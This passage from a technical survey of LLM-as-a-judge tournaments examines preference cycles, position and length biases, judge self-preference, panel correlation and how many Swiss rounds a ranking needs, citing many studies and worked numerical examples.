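Averaging preferences over all instructions removed the cycles almost completely. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the researchers found no cycle among the 1,140 possible triples of the 20 models. When they repeated the analysis with one call per pair in random order, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Cycles are therefore mainly a problem for tournaments that rank answers to a single prompt.

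### Rates for newer judges

Guan and Du measured transitivity in their knockout tournaments of solutions, where each judge assesses one aspect of quality. GPT-5-mini's verdicts were transitive on 89.2 to 95.7 percent of triples, depending on the aspect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 93.2 to 97.5 percent. The judges may be more consistent than these figures suggest, because Guan and Du pick a winner at random when swapping the order of two solutions changes a judge's verdict, and random verdicts can create cycles.

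*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that judges comparing long answers to questions had cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. The two newer models did worse than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The measure leaves out triples in which one answer wins both of the first two matches, because the third match can't then create a cycle. A judge choosing at random would therefore have a cycle rate of at least 33 percent, well above the rates of all three models.

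The lowest rates come from Zarei and colleagues, who counted only triples of summaries in which the judge picked the same winner for each pair in both presentation orders. They found 13 cycles in 2,032 such triples. Four of their eight combinations of judge and prompt layout produced no cycles, and the highest rate for any combination was 1.7 percent.

Even a low rate of cycles can affect many tournaments. If 2 percent of triples are cyclic, a round-robin of eight candidates contains about one cycle on average. Cycles also tend to cluster on certain inputs, so the average rate for a collection may describe few of its tournaments. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures cycle rates separately for each document.

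### Cycles from close matches

Even an unbiased judge with a single standard will produce cycles if its verdicts are partly random. Suppose A is stronger than B by the same amount as B is stronger than C, and the verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model independently. The chance of a cycle depends on how often the stronger neighbour wins:

| Stronger neighbour wins | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
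| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 2% |

This explains why GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles as the models became more alike. Close matches can also produce cycles when a judge mostly repeats its verdicts, as judges often do at temperature 0. When two answers are nearly equal, a small detail of wording may decide the match, and the results of three matches decided this way need not form a consistent order. Repeating the matches may then only reproduce the cycle.

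Whether cycles become rarer in larger tournaments depends on where the added candidates fall on the scale of strength. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if candidates are equally spaced and each addition makes the scale longer, the share of cyclic triples falls roughly as 1/n². This happens because most triples then contain candidates that are far apart, while cycles come almost entirely from close neighbours.

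With three small open models as judges, they found instead that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as n grew, and they treat this as a departure from the Bradley-Terry model. But they varied n by drawing random subsets of the same households and patients. A random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever the judge does, so the result can't be evidence against Bradley-Terry.

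People commonly sample more answers from the same model. If they sample 32 instead of eight, the answers should cover the same range of quality, so the share of cyclic triples should stay about the same while the total number of triples rises from 56 to 4,960.

### Cycles from position bias

A judge that always picks the first candidate shown produces a cycle if the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A. When the order is randomized separately for each pair, a quarter of triples form cycles on average. If the program always shows the candidates in list order, the same judge produces no cycles, and the tournament returns the original list as a consistent ranking.

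Xu and colleagues compared the instructions on which GPT-4-Turbo kept its preference after every swap in the order of the outputs with those on which it didn't. For the three most similar models, its preferences were stable in all three pairs on only 217 of the 805 instructions. They were non-transitive on one of these 217, compared with 67 of the other 588. Zarei and colleagues also found a low rate of non-transitivity among verdicts that survived swapping.

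Neither result shows that position bias caused all the cycles that disappeared. A verdict is more likely to stay the same after the candidates swap positions when one is clearly better, and clear differences also make cycles unlikely. Restricting the analysis to stable verdicts therefore removes close matches as well as position bias.

A more direct test compares two ways of handling position on the same answers. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17 to 44 percent fewer inconsistencies than showing each pair in one random order. The reduction was smallest for the three most similar models, where close matches would cause inconsistencies anyway. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased inconsistencies because it turned many confident but contradictory verdicts into ties, which can also be inconsistent.

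### Cycles from changing criteria

A judge may also weigh different qualities in different matches. It might reasonably pick A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is clearer, and C over A because C is more complete.

*TAME* (2026), which deals with systems that improve their own outputs, gives a numerical example with three categories of quality:

| Candidate | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Average |
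|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

B beats A in two of the three categories, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. If the output that scores higher in most categories wins each comparison, the results form a cycle, even though every score is exact. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with categories in place of voters. A system that replaced its current output whenever it found one that won more categories could cycle through these three forever.

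The same can happen when several judges vote on each match. Guan and Du's transitivity figures are for individual aspect judges, and a vote among five perfectly transitive judges can still produce a cycle.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such cycles in real benchmark data without using a judge. It compared pairs of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, by a vote among measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the subjects. The search tried every set of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but not that most comparisons are cyclic.

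It is harder to show that a single judge produces cycles because its criteria change. Xu and colleagues infer this from the inconsistencies that remained when swapping had no effect. With their standard prompt, they found only one such inconsistency among the three most similar models, which is very little evidence.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers stronger evidence. If a judge scores candidates on one scale with random errors, and A usually beats B while B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. Violations of this rule in all the models and datasets studied were larger than any single ranking with independent errors could explain. One dataset, Moral Machine, asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Preferences about moral dilemmas may well depend on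 more criteria than judgments of summaries or code, so the effect could be smaller in an ordinary tournament.

### What a cycle does to the final ranking

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A round-robin gives A, B and C two wins each and D none. No method that treats every match alike can rank any of the three above another.

A knockout has to produce a winner, which depends on the draw. The winner of each match is listed first:

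| First round | Final | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| A–D, B–C | A–B | A |
| B–D, C–A | B–C | B |
| C–D, A–B | C–A | C |

The candidate that meets D in the first round wins the tournament. Two Swiss rounds with four candidates give the same winner, since the second round also pairs the two first-round winners. A third Swiss round would complete the round-robin and leave A, B and C tied again. The shorter tournament produces a single winner here only because it uses fewer comparisons.

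The bracket draw had a modest effect in Guan and Du's experiments. They ran each knockout with five random brackets, and accuracy varied by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points across four sets of problems with right and wrong answers. Several candidates were often correct, so losing one to a bad draw did little harm. A bad draw matters more when the pool contains only one good candidate or when someone needs a complete ranking.

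### Why a fixed opponent makes it worse

Some benchmarks compare every candidate with the same opponent and rank them by how well they do against it. If A, B and C form a cycle, the ranking depends on which of them is the opponent. Against A, C wins and B loses, so the order is C, A, B. With B as the opponent, the order is A, B, C, and with C it is B, C, A. The benchmark never compares the other two candidates with each other, so the cycle stays hidden and the ranking always looks consistent.

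Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, which gave 20 rankings of the same models. Only 20 percent of the models had the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on the places of 61 percent of the models.

The pooled results contained no cycles, but smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model can explain these changes. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. Differences like this are enough to reorder models of similar strength.

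Some of the changes are probably noise. A win rate over 805 instructions can be off by one or two percentage points by chance, and each fixed opponent gives a new set of win rates. Even a transitive judge with random errors would not have produced 20 identical rankings.

Comparing every model with every other reduces both problems. The round-robin ranking put 30 of the 190 pairs of models in the opposite order from the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, compared with 35 for the ranking based on AlpacaEval's usual fixed opponent. The improvement is small given that ranking 20 models this way takes 190 pairings instead of 19.

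### Making judges more consistent

Asking the judge about each pair in both orders is the simplest remedy, but many systems record a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most inconsistencies came from these ties. Their method adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across both orders and picks the outcome with the highest total.

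Suppose the judge gives a 60 percent chance that A is better, 10 percent that the two tie and 30 percent that B is better. When the order of the two outputs is swapped, the figures are 35 percent for A, 15 for a tie and 50 for B. The usual rule records a tie because the two orders give different winners. *TrustJudge* adds the figures to get 95 for A, 25 for a tie and 80 for B, so A wins.

The researchers counted the sets of four answers that contained at least one inconsistency, including those with ties. The share fell from 11.7 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o and from 7.2 to 1.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, both released in 2024. Each set contains four triples, so these figures are higher than the share of inconsistent triples would be.

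Agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, from 78.7 to 81.5 percent for GPT-4o. But a tie counts as wrong whenever the human-checked verdict has a winner, so even replacing those ties with coin tosses would raise agreement. Like soft labels, the method requires access to the judge's probabilities.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed inconsistent verdicts from the data used to train a judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers in both orders, then grouped answers connected by cycles or ties. Within each group, they ranked the answers by wins and kept only the verdicts that agreed with this ranking, which left about 80 percent of the data. They then trained a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on those verdicts.

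The training lowered the measure of non-transitivity from 64.3 to 50.5 percent. These figures are high because they give the share of answers that belong to an inconsistent group, not the share of inconsistent triples. In the five-candidate example, only three of the ten triples are cyclic, but all five candidates belong to one group, so this measure would be 100 percent. The training made the judge more consistent, but its agreement with humans rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

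Changing the prompt has done less. Xu and colleagues tried several prompts on their three most similar models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Prompt | Stable in all three pairs | Inconsistent, with tie band | Inconsistent, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Standard, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Written reasoning | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Written reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |

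All figures are numbers of instructions out of 805. Giving the judge a checklist of questions about the answers made almost no difference. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning made it less sensitive to the order of the answers but more than doubled its inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the judge to apply criteria that vary from one match to the next.

Another possible reason is that reasoning pushes the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1. If the judge picks the other candidate when their order is swapped, the two probabilities average to about 0.5 and the comparison counts as a tie. This could explain many of the extra inconsistencies in the tie-band column, but not the increase from 23 to 47 without the band.

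Without the tie band, allowing the judge to declare ties nearly doubled the number of non-transitive cases, from 47 to 92. With the tie band, it slightly lowered the number. Many of the additional cases probably come from the judge's ties rather than from cycles.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found, with judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, that written reasoning made pairwise verdicts less transitive, even though it made them more accurate. Guan and Du's results with newer judges give some reason to doubt that this always happens. Those judges' verdicts were transitive on 94.3 to 97.5 percent of triples when the prompt asked for a step-by-step check, and on 89.2 to 94.8 percent when it asked for a direct comparison. However, the two kinds of prompt covered different aspects, which may explain the difference.

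Grading avoids cycles. If the judge gives each candidate one fixed grade, or an average of several, the grades always form an order, apart from ties. That order may still be wrong, and grading brings back the bunched grades that led people to use pairwise comparison.

### Whether a cycle is an error

If the candidates have a true order, at least one verdict in every cycle is wrong. A true order is a fair assumption when the question is which program runs faster or which proof contains fewer errors. But the cycle doesn't show which verdict is wrong, so removing it by reversing the verdict with the narrowest margin may reverse a correct one.

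A cycle often does little damage. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of a judge's inconsistency are often the least important for recovering the ranking, because the candidates are similar in quality. A cycle among the top three answers may affect which one the system returns, but this matters little if they are about equally good. A cycle that includes both the best and the worst candidate is a much stronger sign that something is wrong.

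When quality has several parts, a cycle can accurately describe the judge's preferences. In the *TAME* example, no score is wrong, and rechecking the verdicts would produce the same cycle. Producing a single ranking then requires deciding how much each category matters. With equal weights, all three candidates tie at 0.6. If category 1 counts slightly more than the others, A comes first, then C, then B.

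The designer can make that choice before the tournament by fixing the criteria and their weights, or can rank the candidates separately on each criterion and leave the choice to the reader. Guan and Du's system allows the first approach, since a user can add a criterion and give its vote more weight. Weighted votes can still produce cycles, because each vote records which candidate is better but not by how much. Adding up weighted scores prevents cycles, but the judge must then grade every candidate on a consistent scale.

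## Length, authorship and other preferences that more matches do not remove

Many judges favour longer candidates, or candidates that they or a related model wrote. Unlike position bias, these preferences remain when the order of the candidates is swapped, because the longer output is still longer when it comes second. They needn't cause cycles either, so a judge can be perfectly consistent and still rank candidates by something other than quality.

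### Random errors and constant preferences

Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one always writes more, and the judge picks the longer answer in 55 percent of matches. The chance that the wordier model finishes ahead grows with the number of matches:

| Matches | Wordier model finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 401 | 98% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

If the judge made only random errors, two equally good models would each finish ahead half the time, however many matches they played. A judge that prefers longer answers might instead pick the wordier model 55 percent of the time. But a noisy judge could produce the same result if the wordier model really were slightly better, and then the tournament would be working as intended. The win counts can't distinguish the two cases.

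A judge that picks the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time gives the model that writes longer answers a lead of 35 Elo points. If the shorter answers are really better by 20 points, and this difference and the judge's preference add up, the model that writes them ends up 15 points behind, and more matches only make that false result more certain. If they are better by 100 points, the model stays ahead by 65. A constant preference is therefore most likely to reverse the ranking of candidates of similar quality.

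Chance matters more in a short tournament. Over five matches, this preference adds a quarter of a win on average, while luck alone changes the win count by about 1.1.

### Correcting for length

Khan and colleagues noticed in 2024 that longer arguments gained Elo in their tournament of AI debaters. The debaters' aim was to persuade the judge, so the extra points were not necessarily a mistake, but they are one when the ranking is supposed to measure quality.

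Xu and colleagues' results let us compare the effect of correcting for length with the effect of replacing a fixed opponent with a round-robin. They corrected their two GPT-4-Turbo rankings of 20 models, one from each method, for length. The correction uses a statistical model to predict the judge's preference partly from the difference in length, then recalculates the preference as if the lengths were equal. The table shows the correlations with the human ranking.

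| Ranking | Spearman, uncorrected | Spearman, corrected | Kendall, uncorrected | Kendall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 81.4% | 95.0% | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 96.4% | 68.4% | 86.3% |

Correcting for length raised the Spearman correlation of the fixed-opponent ranking by 13.6 points. Switching to a round-robin raised it by 4.0 points without the correction and by 1.4 points with it. The correction reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order from 35 to 17 out of 190, while the round-robin alone reduced it to 30. The correction needs no extra calls to the judge.

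The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the length correction. The human reference was the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking, which already adjusts for features such as length, so some of the improved agreement may come from adjusting both rankings for length.

Another approach is to equalise the lengths before the tournament starts. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for rewriting until it was within 10 percent of the target length. Among the first drafts, the longer summary won 74 percent of decided pairs. With lengths controlled, it won 57 percent, and the winner's average advantage in length fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

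Not all of that 74 percent was bias. The median first draft from one of the four models, GLM-4.5-Air, was only 23 percent of the length requested, and a good judge would mark down a summary that short because it must leave out things the reader needs. Without human verdicts, the study's results can't separate that justified penalty from a preference for length itself.

### Length preferences in newer judges

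*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, looked at pairs that people called a tie but the judge did not. The judge picked the longer response in 68.7 percent of them, with rates ranging from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less than people did.

Yet *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The highest value, 0.010, was for GPT-4o-mini, which looked strongly biased in *PRIMEAPE*. The study warns against generalising from its single prompt and single measure of length. To find out whether its judge has this bias, a team has to test it on its own task.

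What the extra words contain also affects the judge's choice. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with padded versions of themselves. The Gemini and Llama judges favoured the padding, Claude slightly favoured the shorter answer, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. But when the researchers had cut one answer off, every judge picked the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

Newer judges seem to penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They padded the better of two answers, which can hurt it only if the judge penalises padding, and all five judges showed a bias against it. It is debatable whether this is an error. The researchers instructed the judges to ignore length, but the better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding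 makes an answer less clear. The five judges hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, so position may no longer be the main problem for them.

Recent judges still favour longer answers, even when nobody has deliberately padded them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them. Longer medical answers may well be more complete, so removing the whole effect of length could also remove credit they deserve.

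### Judges and their own outputs

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To separate the two, Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

self-preference = average place given by the other judges − place given by the answer's own author.

The eight models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, and they judged the answers without seeing which model had written each one. All eight placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The judges ranked whole lists instead of pairs, but each place in a list of eight is worth one win in a round-robin, so a model judging its own answer would give it about 1.2 extra wins out of seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

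A simple win rate would not have shown this. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 percent of its competitors, but the other judges also put it first by a wide margin, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answer above 18.8 percent of competitors, which was still higher than the other judges placed it. Without a completed review by physicians, the measure can't show whether the author or the other judges are right when they disagree.

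Judges favor their own outputs even when they can't see who wrote them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names for 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Judges therefore seem to respond to something in the text itself.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied four older open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge saw its own output, but candidates still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other judges. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in a same-family answer as to one in an answer from another family. Controlling for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61 percent, although the researchers don't claim that familiarity causes the effect.

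Other studies find no self-preference. In a study by Zarei and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B rated its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus. Judges differed much more over other models' summaries. GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen3-235B's summaries 13 to 15 points above the consensus, while GPT-OSS-120B rated them 10 to 15 points below it. The study tested only one model judging its own work, and the summaries were very similar, so it could have missed a small effect.

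In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, which removes clues from style. Without labels, the judges no longer favoured their own selections. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the label was true. Model names had no such effect on Ansari and colleagues' judges, perhaps because a name is a less clear sign to a judge that the work is its own.

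A judge may also favour its own wrong answer just because the problem is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

### Excluding the authors from the vote

The usual safeguard is recusal, where a model doesn't judge matches involving its own work. In the Reconstruction benchmark, Chen and colleagues have four models propose research ideas, and only the two models that aren't competing judge each match. If Claude Opus 4.8's idea is up against GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 each vote twice, once with the ideas in each order. Across the tournament, each model votes on all three pairings of its rivals, so all four have an equal say.

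Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that excluding the author from the judging panel isn't enough if a related model stays on it. Reconstruction avoids this because its four models come from four different developers. When a single model writes all the candidates, as in choosing the best of sixteen answers, self-preference gives no candidate an advantage, though a preference for familiar text could still favour the most conventional one.

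Recusal works less well when judges grade ideas one at a time. After the tournament, the same four models decide whether each winning idea matches the one in the published paper, again leaving out the model that wrote the winning idea. Claude and GPT are more lenient graders than Kimi and GLM. Kimi's ideas therefore get an easier panel than Claude's, because recusal removes a strict judge from Kimi's panel and a lenient one from Claude's. Leniency doesn't matter in a match, because every vote goes to one of the two ideas.

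Recusal also doesn't correct for length. The final ideas in Reconstruction averaged 114 words, compared with 56 for ideas from the single models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may explain part of the higher match rate. The models could revise their ideas after a review, so the extra length may not have come from the tournament.

### What a panel of judges can repair

A panel of judges can outvote a preference that only one of them has, such as a model's preference for its own work, but not one that most of them share. Adding judges strengthens a shared preference, as adding matches does. Suppose three judges each independently pick the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time. The majority then picks the longer answer 57 percent of the time, and a majority of nine such judges picks it 62 percent of the time.

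Judges also tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, which reduces the value of each extra vote. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

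On one of Kohli's datasets, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 67.5 percent for the average member and 71.8 percent for the best. On two others, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, finding the best judge requires labelled data, and a team without any may reasonably prefer the panel to a judge picked at random.

Stronger judges are not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses with known winners:

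| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges come from different companies but still share most of their few errors. Adding small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges and raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.5 points, but the three strongest judges alone were more accurate. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel reached 71.3 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for the three strongest judges.

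A tournament that counts each vote from a panel of judges as a separate match will look more conclusive than it is. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79 percent of the time when they treated every vote from a ten-judge panel as independent, but 52 percent when they treated each pair as one observation.

The choice of panel can also change the winner. In Awuni and colleagues' data, replacing a panel balanced across model families with other panels changed 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes.

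### Evidence against comparing

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue that judges are easier to distract when they compare answers than when they grade each one separately. For pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they had the answer the judge had rejected rewritten to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of pairs when it compared the two directly, and in about 9 percent when it graded them separately. The four judges were Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, and the result was similar for large and small ones.

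In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions, so neither should have won. Grades tied in 85 to 93 percent of these pairs, while direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 percent. The researchers also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. These models rose sharply in the ranking under direct comparison, but the ranking changed much less under grading.

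These results conflict with the main argument for tournaments, which is that comparing two candidates draws the judge's attention to their differences. That is useful when the candidates differ in quality, but harmful when they differ only in tone. Grades are more stable partly because they are coarse. If most answers get the same grade, a change in style seldom changes the order. But coarse grades also hide differences in quality, which GPT-5 could often detect by direct comparison in Landesberg's study.

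But coarseness doesn't explain everything. Tripathi and colleagues took two answers, one that followed all the formatting instructions and one that broke one or two of them, and made the second more assertive. Direct comparison then became much less accurate at picking the first, while grading stayed accurate. They recommend grading for tasks with a clear criterion, such as instruction-following and correctness. Their evidence is weaker for open-ended work such as research ideas, because on MT-Bench they measured only whether the verdict changed, not whether it was right.

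Tone can still sway some of the newest judges. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. These models are attractive for large tournaments because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. But when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 percent.

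## How the ranking depends on the number of rounds

Playing more rounds slowly reduces both the number of ties between candidates and the effect of the judge's random mistakes. Si and colleagues settled on five rounds for research ideas, but five rounds still leave large groups of candidates tied, and the test behind that choice doesn't show that five is better than four or six.

### How many candidates share each score

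A candidate can win anything from 0 to R matches in R rounds, so without draws there are only R + 1 possible scores. Swiss pairing also fixes, almost exactly, how many candidates finish on each of them. Everyone starts on zero. In each round, candidates with equal scores play each other, so half of every score group gains a point and the other half stays where it is. After R rounds, the number of candidates with k wins is therefore about

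n · C(R,k) / 2^R,

where C(R,k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of R. For 1,200 candidates and five rounds, this gives about 37 candidates with five wins, 188 with four, 375 with three, 375 with two, 188 with one and 37 with none.

The formula doesn't include the judge's accuracy. A judge that picks winners at random produces the same spread of scores as a perfect judge, but with different candidates in each group, so a tidy spread isn't evidence that the judge can tell good candidates from bad ones.

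Extra rounds break up ties, but each one breaks up fewer than the last. In a large pool, the chance that two random candidates have the same score after R rounds is C(2R,R)/4^R, or roughly 1/√(πR). That is 25 percent after five rounds and 13 percent after twenty, so quadrupling the number of matches only halves the number of tied pairs. Giving all n candidates different win counts takes at least n − 1 rounds, which is a full round-robin. Tie-breaks and Bradley-Terry strengths separate candidates sooner, but they rely on opponents' results, which are weak evidence in the early rounds.

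The formula is slightly off when a score group has an odd number of members. It also no longer holds for the top of the table after about log₂ n rounds, when the unbeaten group would contain less than one candidate and the leaders have to play opponents with lower scores.

### What log₂ n rounds can settle

With a perfect judge, the best candidate never loses, and the number of unbeaten candidates halves in each round. After log₂ n rounds, rounded up, only the best of the n candidates is still unbeaten. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 candidates and eleven for 1,200.

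After ten rounds among 1,024 candidates, second place is uncertain. The second-best has lost once, to the best, but nine other candidates also have one loss, so the ten are tied on wins.

Ten rounds are too few to guarantee recovering the full order of 1,024 candidates, however the results are analyzed. There are 1,024! possible orders, and in the worst case each match rules out at most half of those that remain. Even a perfect judge therefore needs at least log₂(1,024!) matches, about 8,769, to be sure of identifying the right order. Each round has 512 matches, so ten rounds supply 5,120, and at least 18 rounds are needed.

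### What an unreliable judge adds

A judge that makes mistakes can remove the best candidate from the unbeaten group in any round. If the judge picks the better candidate in 90 percent of matches, the best of 1,024 candidates wins all ten rounds only 35 percent of the time. At 71.4 percent accuracy, it does so 3 percent of the time.

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, worked out how the number of comparisons has to grow when each one can be wrong. They assumed that errors are independent and that the better item wins with at least some fixed probability above one half. Q is the chance of failure that the user accepts. Their results give the rate of growth, up to a constant factor that depends on the judge:

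| Goal | Comparisons needed grow as |
|---|---|
| Find the best of n | n log(1/Q) |
| Find the K-th best | n log(m/Q), where m is the smaller of K and n − K |
| Sort all n | n log(n/Q) |

Without errors, finding the best takes n − 1 comparisons. The simplest protection against errors is to repeat each comparison about log(n/Q) times and take the majority, which makes it unlikely that any of the n results is wrong. Feige and colleagues proved that better methods avoid this logarithmic increase for sorting and for finding the best. Sorting takes about n log n comparisons even with a perfect judge, and for a fixed Q, errors multiply that number only by a constant. Finding the best still takes only about n comparisons, because most mistakes between weaker candidates don't matter.

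A knockout can be arranged like the American basketball championship, with each pair playing one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. Pairs therefore play more games when fewer candidates are left, and the total is about three games per candidate regardless of the number of candidates. With a judge that is right 90 percent of the time, the best of 1,024 candidates wins this knockout about 86 percent of the time, using about 3,000 games. Ten Swiss rounds take 5,120 games because even the weakest candidates play in every round.

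The extra games help only if the judge can correct its mistakes when asked again. The test of five-vote majorities in *SABER-MATH* suggested that a model often repeats them. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies the harder case in which each pair can be judged only once, though errors on different pairs are still independent.

In their model, even a complete round-robin can't recover the true order of a large pool. For any two neighbours in the true order, every other candidate is either better than both or worse than both. If the judge is equally accurate on every pair, matches against those candidates don't help to separate the two, so the only useful evidence is their own match, which the judge may get wrong. In a pool of 1,200 candidates, a judge that is right 71.4 percent of the time would misjudge about 343 of the 1,199 neighbouring pairs.

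Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts misplaces candidates by a bounded number of places on average, however large the pool, and that the largest error grows only as log n, where n is the number of candidates. About n log n well-chosen comparisons are enough to find such an order, so most of a round-robin is unnecessary. But the bounds are loose. With 71.4 percent accuracy, the bound on the average error is about 220 places, which is of little use with 1,200 candidates.

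*Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) proves that if a judge with constant accuracy makes N comparisons of randomly drawn pairs from n outputs, the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order is at most about n³/N, apart from logarithmic factors. A tournament of R rounds has N = nR/2 matches, so doubling the number of rounds halves this bound.

### Testing one to six rounds on 1,200 papers

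Si and colleagues chose the number of rounds by testing their tournament on papers that reviewers had already scored. They collected 1,200 papers on language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and rewrote them in the format of their project proposals. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Given random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the model identified the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 61.1 percent for GPT-4o.

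They then used one to six Swiss rounds to rank all the papers and compared the average review scores of the top ten and the bottom ten. The second column below comes from the formula for score groups, and the last column comes from a simple model explained further down.

| Rounds | Papers sharing the top score | Top ten | Bottom ten | Gap | Gap in a smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6.28 | 5.72 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
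| 2 | 300 | 6.14 | 5.24 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 150 | 5.83 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 75 | 5.94 | 4.99 | 0.95 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 37 | 6.42 | 4.69 | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 19 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

Five rounds gave the largest gap, so the researchers used five in all their experiments.

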